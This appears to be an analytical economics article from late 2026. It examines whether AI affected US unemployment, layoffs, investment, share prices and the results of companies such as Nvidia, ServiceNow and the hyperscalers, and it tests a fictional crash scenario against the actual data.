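Analysts disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called it "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted a job already had one (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). James Knightley of the bank ING was less impressed, saying that unemployment had fallen mostly because people had left the workforce (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

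The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. To keep it steady, an economy needs only enough new jobs for the people joining the labor force:

jobs needed each month ≈ monthly growth of the labor force × (1 − unemployment rate)

To keep unemployment at 4%, the economy needs to add 144,000 jobs a month if the labor force grows by 150,000 people a month, and about 29,000 if it grows by 30,000. If the labor force shrinks, the economy can lose jobs without unemployment rising. These figures are approximate because the government counts jobs and unemployed people in separate surveys.

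Immigration used to supply many of the new workers. Dean Baker, a co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the 47,000 jobs a month that employers added from September to November were enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). Slow job growth is therefore weaker evidence of economic trouble than it was a few years ago. Because unemployment can stay low even when employers add few jobs, a low rate is also weaker evidence that the economy is healthy.

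Some people who lost work to AI might have stopped looking, and the official rate would then miss them. The labor force shrank by a million over the year, Rainey reported, and 6.9 million people were unemployed in November. At a rate of 4.0%, that implies a labor force of about 172.5 million. Counting the whole missing million as unemployed gives an upper limit:

(6.9 + 1.0) ÷ (172.5 + 1.0) ≈ 4.6%

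That is slightly above January's rate and far from a recession. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the million must have retired or left the country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) found that 5.7 million people wanted a job but were not looking in August, little changed that month. Only 441,000 people had given up looking because they thought there were no jobs for them.

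The unemployment rate also misses people who take worse jobs. The product manager in the Citrini memo who ends up driving for Uber counts as employed. If such moves were common, more people would probably be working part time because they could not find full-time work, but the number doing so fell by 414,000 in August, to 4.4 million. That is mildly reassuring, though the figure also leaves out someone who drives 40 hours a week for a quarter of their old pay.

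Hourly wages rose 3.0% in the year to November, while prices rose about 3.7%. Employers usually have to raise wages faster than that when unemployment is low and the labor force is shrinking. Fear of AI might be making workers less willing to demand raises or change jobs. But companies were also hiring slowly, which gives workers fewer job offers to bargain with, and wages often lag behind prices for a while when inflation jumps.

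### The war, oil prices and AI investment

Higher oil prices reduced what households could buy in 2026, as job losses from AI would have. Inflation figures help separate the two, because energy prices affect the price index for everything households buy much more than the version that excludes food and energy. The table uses annual rates from the government's June and August estimates.

| | All prices | Without food and energy |
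|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| April–June | 5.3% | 3.6% |

In the second quarter, the first full one after the war began, food and energy added 1.7 percentage points to inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026). Oil probably accounted for most of that. Food and energy added only 0.2 points in the first quarter, so inflation was already high before the war could have had much effect. The split is rough, because expensive fuel also raises air fares and other prices that count as neither food nor energy. By October, prices were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, or 3.3% without food and energy. Oil prices had still not returned to normal in December, when reports of attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz raised them by almost 5% in a day.

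AI had a clearer effect on investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%.

These figures exaggerate how much AI added to growth, because many of the chips come from abroad. Suppose a cloud company spends $15 million on a data center, $10 million of it on imported chips and $5 million on American builders. Investment rises by $15 million and imports by $10 million, but GDP rises by only $5 million because it counts only what a country produces itself. Imports grew at a 12.5% rate in the second quarter and were the main reason the first estimate of that quarter's growth was weak, according to *US economy expanded at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter* (Wiseman, 2026).

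The boom may also have hurt other parts of the economy. Home building shrank at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter, and Rainey blamed data centers for squeezing it out. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blamed high mortgage rates instead. Mortgage rates fit the timing better, since housing investment had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters. The two causes overlap if heavy borrowing for data centers helps keep interest rates high.

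Even with those deductions, AI was supporting the economy in 2026. Growth held up through an oil shock and high interest rates. Consumer spending also grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter, so growth did not depend only on data centers.

### The Citrini scenario's forecasts so far

CitriniResearch dated some of its fictional events to 2026, so readers can now compare them with what happened. The job openings figure comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

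| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| GDP before inflation adjustment grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate in 2026 | 5.8% in the first quarter and 8.0% in the second, by the summer's estimates |
| Wages fall behind prices for most of 2026 | Wages up 3.0% and prices up about 3.7% in the year to November |
| Job openings fall below 5.5 million in October | 7.7 million, the most since May 2024 |
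| About 1.7 unemployed people for each opening | About 0.9 |
| The ten-year Treasury yield starts to fall from 4.3% toward 3.2% | 5.02% on December 4 |

The first two forecasts look right, but mostly because of inflation, not because AI made companies far more productive, which is why output soars in the memo. Most of the 8.0% nominal growth in the second quarter of 2026 was inflation, since real growth was 1.5% in the same estimate. Inflation also explains much of why wages fell behind.

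The memo's labor forecasts were wrong. Actual job openings were 40% higher than in its scenario. Its figures also imply more unemployment than it mentions. With 5.5 million openings and 1.7 unemployed people for each, about 9.4 million people, or roughly 5.4% of the labor force, would be out of work. The actual unemployment rate in October was 4.1%.

The scenario was just as far off on bonds. In it, investors expect weak spending to lead the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, so they buy bonds, which pushes up prices and lowers yields. But in December 2026, traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, because inflation was high and growth was strong. In the memo, the ten-year yield falls to 3.2% over four months, a period that ends around February 2027. To reach that level by then, it would have to drop by 1.8 percentage points.

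In the memo, job postings also fall sharply in software, finance and consulting in November and December. The rise in total openings makes that less likely, but a shortage of nurses or electricians could raise the total even if office jobs collapsed. In February, Flight cited an 11% rise in software postings, but that figure is too old to settle the question.

The memo's main events are set in 2027 and 2028 and remain untested. To get from November's 4.0% to the memo's 10.2%, unemployment would have to rise by about a third of a point every month for 19 months. In the recession that began in December 2007, unemployment took 22 months to rise from 5% to 10%. The spiral could still start later than in the memo, but the early signs described there have not appeared.

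### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find work, publishes the most widely quoted count of AI layoffs. It counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and records the reasons they give. In November 2026 employers announced 75,321 cuts, 71% more than in October and the most for any November since 2022, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

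Companies gave AI as the reason for 20,992 of those cuts, or 28%. From January to November they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. These figures come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an account of the Challenger report by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

Employers attributed a larger share of job cuts to AI, but they announced 41% fewer cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, and their hiring plans were up 36%. If AI were causing many additional layoffs, the total should have risen. Some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, as critics accused Block of doing.

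The monthly figures are also erratic. November's count was more than 16 times October's, which implies that companies blamed AI for only about 1,300 cuts in October. AI's capabilities did not change that much in a month, so a few large announcements evidently determine the monthly count. Some of these announcements cover many years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030.

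Such announcements can overstate the effect of AI because a company may never carry out the whole plan, or may carry it out by not replacing people who leave. They can also understate the effect because a company can stop hiring without announcing it. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported advice from Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast that employers who cite AI should name the work it changes. That would make their claims easier to check.

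Even taken at face value, the job cuts companies blamed on AI were small for an economy of this size. They averaged about 39,000 a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, shrinking or closing businesses shed 7.3 million jobs, about 190 times as many, while others added 7.4 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job gains 7.4 million, losses 7.3 million, during first quarter 2026*. The Citrini memo's example of a 2% fall in white-collar employment would mean about 1.6 million lost jobs, 11 times as many as companies blamed on AI from January to November.

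Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of the November count that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI for job cuts, "not just technology companies", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Pandemic overhiring, which critics blamed for Block's cuts, is a less likely explanation at these companies, though they have been automating for decades.

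### Young workers and jobs that never open

AI could considerably damage some careers without increasing layoffs or noticeably raising the unemployment rate. Suppose 5 million people work in occupations where AI can do much of a beginner's job. In a normal year, 10% of them leave and employers hire 500,000 replacements. If employers fill only half of those places, graduates trying to enter those occupations will find half as many openings, although nobody has lost a job. Even if all 250,000 people who missed out stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only 0.15 percentage points. Most would find other work, so the actual rise would be smaller.

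Research up to late 2026 is broadly consistent with this. According to CFi.CN's summary of several studies, AI had not caused mass unemployment, but large companies using it laid off a higher proportion of their staff, and people early in their careers were more affected.

The finding about large companies is hard to interpret because companies choose whether to use AI. A company that has already decided to cut costs may buy AI as part of that plan. It would then lay off more people than its rivals even if the software did nothing useful.

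Evidence on young workers has a similar weakness. If employment of people under 26 fell by 10% among programmers and rose by 2% among nurses, AI might explain the 12-point gap, but so might high interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom, which affected software companies more than hospitals. Researchers can address this by comparing young programmers with older ones at the same companies, since a slump in software should affect both. If employment falls only among the young, AI becomes a more likely cause. But a slump could still produce that pattern, because companies that are short of money often stop hiring beginners first and keep experienced staff.

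Official industry figures are consistent with AI replacing some workers. Information companies, which include software publishers, were among the leading contributors to output growth in the first quarter, but they lost jobs in August while total employment rose by 162,000. If AI worked as Dorsey claimed, an industry would produce more with fewer people. But the two figures are from different parts of the year, and earlier overhiring could also explain them, as at Block.

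### Whether households were afraid

People who fear for their jobs tend to spend less and save more, so household spending gives some idea of whether fear of AI had spread beyond investors. Growth in consumer spending weakened to an annual rate of 0.5% in the first quarter, according to the estimate published in August. The Citrini memo and Shumer's warning both appeared that quarter, but the quarter began well before either was published, and fast-rising prices are a simpler explanation for the weak spending.

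Spending then recovered to a 3.4% rate in the second quarter, although companies kept announcing AI layoffs. A survey in early December found that consumer sentiment was still improving, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Prices seem to have troubled people more than AI did. When Xinhua asked Clay Ramsay, a researcher at the University of Maryland, how Democrats might create jobs after winning the midterm elections, he talked about making the cost of imported goods more predictable so that employers would be "less afraid to hire".

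Consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, stalled in October, and households saved 4.1% of their income, up from 3.6% in September. They may have saved more out of fear, as the Citrini memo describes, but incomes also rose 0.7% in October, and people rarely spend all of a raise in the month they get it.

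## What company results have shown since

By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's sales had doubled from a year earlier, and the hyperscalers had raised their spending plans again. ServiceNow, which the Citrini memo had used as an example of a software company in trouble, was still growing by about 20% a year. Investors sold shares in all of these companies despite these results.

### Share prices since February

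The war with Iran made Brent oil swing between roughly $72 and $114 a barrel, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). US shares still rose over the following months. The October level in the table comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026), the November level from Phillips's *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe* (2026), and the December close from Xinhua.

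| Date | S&P 500 | Change since February 27 |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 6,878.88 | – |
| October 28 | About 7,728 | +12.3% |
| November 20 | About 6,957 | +1.1% |
| December 4 | 7,297.07 | +6.1% |

The index fell 10% in just over three weeks, losing almost all its gains since February. It then recovered a little less than half of the loss.

The S&P 500 fell for the seventh day in a row on November 20, two days after Anthropic went public. In *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, Tangermann (2026) took the timing as a sign that investors doubted whether the money and debt behind the AI boom would pay off. Timing is weak evidence, since investors can also push other shares down by selling them to buy into a big listing. But the losses were concentrated in technology. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 4.8%, while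 the Dow fell 1.2%.

Nvidia fell 14% that day. It probably made up about 6% of the S&P 500 by then, so it accounted for roughly 0.8 percentage points of the index's 3.0% drop, and other companies accounted for the rest.

### The hyperscalers' cash is running down

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four big spenders' capital expenditure between July and September at more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

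| Company | Capex, July–September | Change from a year earlier | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | – | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |

Together the companies planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $650 billion planned as of February. Microsoft had just cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Executives expected to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought the combined total would probably reach $1 trillion that year.

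The four companies increasingly need outside money to pay for this. Their free cash flow over 12 months fell to $62.4 billion, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall included a European fine and an inventory of its own AI chips that it was preparing to sell, so part of the shortfall should not recur. Still, Mike O'Rourke's February warning about the customers' free cash flow turned out to be right.

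Customers wanted the capacity. Cloud companies had orders reaching into 2028, according to *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体. Miller's *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (2026) reported strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft. Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts, "We can fund this plan," and said AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

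AWS had revenue of $128.7 billion in 2025. It would have to grow about 41% a year to reach $1 trillion in 2031, or about 20% a year to reach it in 2036. The slower rate is close to AWS's recent growth, while the faster one would require the AI boom to continue at full speed for another five years. Shareholders were not persuaded, and Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, described the same reaction Amazon had met in February.

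The companies have also lost some of their freedom to stop spending. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that have not started yet. The purchases equal more than four years of capex at the 2026 rate, although they also cover energy and chips for resale. By comparison, the purchase commitments at Nvidia that alarmed Michael Burry in February totaled $95 billion.

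Some of the borrowing barely appears in the companies' accounts. Dario Perkins, chief macro strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, gave Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana as an example in an October report, summarized in 董's *AI崩盘终极推演* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The project costs about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, backed by Meta's commitment to rent the building for 20 years. Because the contract consists of five leases of four years each, Meta's balance sheet shows only a small part of the debt. Perkins estimated such hidden liabilities across the AI industry at $1.5–2 trillion.

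### What customers pay for AI

OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, according to media reports that Xinhua cited. The reports linked the shortfall to a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

A year earlier, Sam Altman had put the figure at about $20 billion. Growth from $20 billion to $50 billion in a year averages 8% a month, so two months at that rate would have added about $8 billion. The pause is noticeable but short, and OpenAI had been ahead of what it told investors in February. In February, it needed to grow about 85% a year to reach $280 billion of revenue in 2030, but from $50 billion it needs about 60% a year.

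Anthropic grew much faster. In *The SaaS debt trap*, a Fortune commentary, Messer (2026) cited reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July, and that it was on track to pass $100 billion within the year. Even at Anthropic's July level, the two companies' combined annualized revenue was at least $115 billion, about four times the total at the end of 2025.

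Some of OpenAI's missing revenue may have gone to Anthropic. That would be bad for OpenAI and for suppliers that built data centers relying on its contracts, but it would not mean customers wanted less AI.

The reliability of this revenue depends on who pays it. Perkins wrote that about 80% of the two companies' revenue came from 1% of their customers, most of them AI start-ups that lose money and depend on venture capital. The 1% figure means little by itself, because a large company and a person with a monthly subscription each count as one customer. The start-ups' dependence on venture capital matters more. If a start-up raises $10 million and spends $6 million of it on Anthropic's models, Anthropic's sales rise by $6 million before the start-up has earned anything from its own customers. Those sales end when investors stop funding the start-up.

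The revenue is also small compared with the spending. Under the rough method used earlier for $650 billion of capex, a single year's spending of $730 billion would require about $385 billion of revenue a year for five years. That falls to about $320 billion if a third of the money buys assets that last 15 years. Alphabet's latest mix was close to that, with 65% of its technical spending going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. Payments to OpenAI and Anthropic are only part of AI revenue, but they are the part outsiders can see most clearly.

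Perkins cited studies that put the revenue AI would need by 2030 at $2.5–3 trillion a year, around 14 times the current level. The rough method gives a similar figure, about $2.6 trillion a year, if capex stays at $1 trillion a year until five years of spending overlap.

### Why growth only has to slow

TS Lombard argued in its report that the AI spending boom could well end in early 2028. Perkins thought that slower growth in spending, even without a fall, would be enough to end it, because AI companies make long-term promises that they can keep only by raising more money, and investors provide that money because they assume fast growth.

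Growth in the hyperscalers' spending could easily slow. They plan to spend about 80% more in 2026 than in 2025. If they spend a trillion dollars in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, the increase will be about 37%. Nvidia has told investors to expect 75% growth in roughly the same period. It could manage that by selling more to other customers or by taking a larger share of each data center's budget, but if it doesn't, its shareholders could be disappointed even in a year of record capex.

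Profits could suffer at about the same time. A company starts subtracting the cost of a data center from its profits only when the center opens, and an AI company that has agreed to rent one doesn't count the rent until then. Perkins compared this to the "teaser rates" on US mortgages before 2008, which started low and then jumped. As more data centers open, he wrote, the finances of AI companies could change fundamentally within 12 months.

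His list of six possible triggers also included a revenue shortfall, a credit squeeze, stock market listings that reveal how AI companies really make money, a sudden glut of chips, and a political backlash after a security disaster. He estimated that AI companies would have to sell about $700 billion of bonds in 2027, including $400 billion from the hyperscalers.

His estimate of the damage is easy to check. Technology makes up about 40% of the US stock market. If technology shares fall 40% and the rest fall 20%, the market loses

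0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 20% = 28%

which he rounded to 30%, or about $20 trillion. For lenders, he started with $2.9 trillion of AI-related debt and treated a quarter of it as exposed. He assumed that 35% of the exposed debt would default and that lenders would recover between a quarter and half of the money:

$2.9 trillion × 25% × 35% × (50% to 75%) ≈ $127–190 billion

Shareholders would thus lose more than 100 times as much as lenders, so Perkins expected a mild recession like those of 1990 and 2001, with US output about 2% lower, rather than a banking crisis like that of 2008. Losing 800,000 construction jobs would add about half a percentage point to the unemployment rate.

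The weakest part of the forecast is Perkins's expectation that the Federal Reserve would soften the recession by cutting interest rates. In early December, traders were almost certain that it was about to raise them because of inflation. A crash would probably bring inflation down, though perhaps not at once. The date is also little more than an educated guess, and a forecast with six possible triggers will be easy to fit to whatever happens. Perkins advised investors not to bet on a crash yet, since the boom could last for years.

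Two of his triggers have at least come closer since October. Anthropic has listed its shares, which will force it to publish detailed accounts, and OpenAI has missed a revenue target.

He also linked overinvestment to job losses, a connection neither side had emphasized in February. AI could destroy more jobs after the boom than during it. If AI shares crashed, companies short of money might automate more work to cut costs, as many did with internet technology during the 2009 recession.

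### Nvidia's results and its scandal

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that. Gross margin was 74.8%, almost the same as in February, so Nvidia had not needed to cut prices to double its sales. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, which partly answers the complaint that it was giving its cash to other AI companies instead.

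Analysts had expected revenue of $109.1 billion, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter, $130 billion, also beat their average forecast. Colette Kress now gave investors the long-range forecast they had wanted in February, raising her prediction of growth in the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%.

If Nvidia's first quarter matched its guidance of $78 billion, its revenue for the current year will be about $420 billion. Growth of 75% would raise that to $735 billion, about as much as all four hyperscalers combined planned to spend on everything in 2026.

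Yet Nvidia's shares lost 14% three days after these results. The table shows what else happened around that time.

| Date | Event | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive | Falling all week |
| November 17 | Strong results; the Wall Street Journal reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating Nvidia | Up more than 4% after hours |
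| November 20 | Reuters reports that the SEC is looking at possible accounting issues | Down 14.0% |
| November 23 | The board brings Huang back | Up more than 30% on the news |
| December 3 | Senators question Huang about chips that ended up in China | – |
| December 4 | Semafor reports that Nvidia will probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing | Down 7.8% |
| December 4, after the close | Nvidia confirms the delay | Down roughly another 4% |

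Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials have accused of having ties to Chinese intelligence. The board rejected his offer to return but reinstated him days later, apparently at President Trump's urging (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do".

Nvidia's shares closed at $125.53 on November 20, leaving the company's market value about $2.7 trillion below its October peak, according to Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*. The article, in China's state-run Global Times, also repeated Reuters' caution that investigations "are not evidence of wrongdoing". AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reported that the inquiry was at an early stage.

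The rise after Huang's return is the best sign that these falls were not mainly about demand for AI. Recovering from a 14% fall takes a rise of about 16%. In *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Varghese reported a jump of nearly twice that, although there had been no new chip orders. Investors may have valued Huang himself, or they may have read the government's support as a promise that the investigations would end leniently.

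The scandal does not explain all of the fall in Nvidia's shares, though. By November 20 they had fallen for seven weeks in a row, so the fall began about a month before Huang resigned. The scandal also bears on Nvidia's revenue, because if some of its chips reached China through other countries, some of its sales were to buyers whom US rules exclude, and stricter controls could end those sales. Huang told senators that the chips probably leaked from a "customer's customer's customer" (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief*).

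Nvidia's troubles also make its good results less certain. In its December 4 notice, Nvidia admitted "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, which are meant to keep its accounts accurate. It told investors to stop relying on earlier assurances about those controls from its managers and auditor. The board was also examining certain shipments in Taiwan and a former sales chief's undisclosed relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said the weaknesses had not led to any misstatement in its past accounts.

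Nvidia's results can be checked against its customers' accounts. The hyperscalers, which provide about half of Nvidia's data center revenue, reported that their own spending had risen 84%. That does not confirm Nvidia's exact figure, but it would be hard to reconcile with weak demand.

Investors had become far more cautious all the same. At November 20's price, Nvidia was worth about $3.0 trillion:

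$3.0 trillion ÷ $130 billion ≈ $23 for each dollar of next quarter's sales

That was down from $57.7 on February 26. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the scandal and how much from doubt about 2028.

The fall on December 4 is easier to interpret, because Nvidia's rivals fell about as far. With an hour of trading left, the Associated Press reported that Nvidia and Broadcom were down 8.1% and AMD was down 7.8%. A late filing at Nvidia should not hurt AMD, which might even gain customers from it. The news about OpenAI's revenue could hurt all three, since they supply OpenAI. Oracle, another supplier, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Most S&P 500 stocks rose. The pattern was the same as on February 26, but stronger, and it fits the worry about overinvestment well.

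### ServiceNow's October

In the Citrini memo, ServiceNow's growth slows sharply in October 2026 as its clients lay off staff and cancel licenses. The company reported its actual results on October 28.

| | July–September 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.11 billion | +20.5% |
| Contracted revenue due within 12 months | $13.65 billion | +20.5% |
| Adjusted net profit | $1.04 billion | +5% |
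| Net profit | $277 million | −45% |

Clients were not canceling in large numbers. ServiceNow raised its forecast for 2026 subscription revenue and expected growth of 21.5% in the last quarter of the year, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026). It also raised its target for the annual value of new AI contracts signed during the year to $1.7 billion. Its purchase of Armis, a security company, earlier in the year probably added to its sales, so the older business may have grown a little more slowly than these figures suggest.

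The shares fell more than 24% the next day anyway. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* pointed to the company's forecast that growth in contracted revenue would slow from 20.5% to 18.5%. In the earlier example of a subscription company, a drop of two percentage points in expected growth cut the value of the shares by 29%. ServiceNow's forecast covered only one quarter, but investors seem to have treated it as the start of a longer slowdown. Workday also fell more than 6%, and Salesforce more than 4%.

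It was not the first time. The April headline *Investors continue to punish ServiceNow despite strong earnings* (Kahn, 2026) would have been equally accurate in October.

ServiceNow's net profit fell largely because of acquisitions, and AI taking customers had little to do with it. Acquisition costs cut the operating margin from 17% to 9.5%. After buying Armis, the company also had less cash earning interest and more debt to pay interest on.

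The worry about business disruption has hurt ServiceNow's share price, but its sales have hardly suffered. The same may be true of some cybersecurity companies. SentinelOne, which competes with CrowdStrike, raised its revenue forecast in December, and its shares jumped on a day when AI shares were falling, The Straits Times reported. A few good results don't rule out trouble later, because large companies usually sign software contracts that run for years. A client that decided in February to replace a product might still be paying for it.

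### A misguided panic or a debt trap?

In August, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Steven Tian and Henriques argued in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (2026) that investors had driven down the share prices of some of the companies most likely to gain from AI. ("SaaS", or software as a service, is software that customers rent over the internet.) Their main example was Salesforce. An AI agent that tries to close a sale needs to know who the customer is, what they bought before and what the contract allows, and Salesforce already stores that information. The data should become more valuable as AI models get cheaper. Annual recurring revenue from Salesforce's own AI agents rose from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months.

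That is fast growth from a small base, at a company with tens of billions of dollars in total sales. The article also calls the list of vulnerable software companies long. Investors had already moved somewhat toward the article's view of Salesforce. The company's shares were down about 20% for the year in August, compared with about 30% in mid-February.

In September, Messer drew nearly the opposite conclusion from falling AI prices, arguing that cheap models also let a competitor build a replacement for Salesforce cheaply. To show how fast a business can shrink, Messer cited Jasper, an AI writing software company whose yearly revenue fell from $120 million to $55 million when the underlying models improved. But Jasper had no store of customer records to protect it, so its decline is better evidence about thin products built on other companies' models than about Salesforce.

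The disagreement is mainly about whether customers can easily take their data elsewhere. The most useful evidence will be whether they renew their contracts, and at what price. ServiceNow's growth in contracted revenue has slowed, which slightly supports Messer's view, but it was still 18.5%.

Messer's larger warning was about debt. When their share prices fell, Salesforce and others borrowed heavily and bought back their own shares, which Messer expected to end in a "debt-driven death loop". A simple example shows the danger. A company has 500 million shares priced at $100 each. It borrows $10 billion at 6% interest and buys back 100 million of them. Ignoring tax, its profit per share changes as follows:

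| Operating profit | Profit per share without the loan | Profit per share with the loan |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $8.00 | $8.50 |
| $3 billion | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $2 billion | $4.00 | $3.50 |
| $0.6 billion | $1.20 | $0.00 |

The buyback makes each remaining share more valuable while business is good. If the company loses enough customers to AI, the loan makes the damage worse, and the company has less money left to improve its products. Managers who believe investors have panicked have good reason to buy shares cheaply, so whether the buybacks are sensible or reckless depends on whether Sonnenfeld and Henriques are right.

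ServiceNow had a mild form of the problem but was not close to a death loop. Interest on its debt helped push its adjusted profit two cents a share below forecasts, but it was still earning about $1 billion a quarter by that measure.

The two articles also differ on the data centers. Messer thinks that building them is a sound business and that software debt is the real bubble. Sonnenfeld and Henriques think AI models are becoming interchangeable, which would protect Salesforce but make it harder for OpenAI, Anthropic and their suppliers to earn back what they have spent. A reader persuaded by their argument about software therefore has more reason to worry about overinvestment.

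Good results at large listed companies are little guide to the loans that worried UBS in February, which mostly went to smaller companies that already had more debt and less cash. Private credit funds are now also lending to AI companies and data centers. Perkins expected AI companies other than the hyperscalers to owe private lenders about $650 billion by the end of 2027. Blue Owl, a large manager of such funds, is also the majority owner of Meta's data center in Louisiana. A firm that lends to both software companies and data centers has some protection if only one group gets into trouble. But if AI works well and competition keeps it cheap, both kinds of loan could go bad together.
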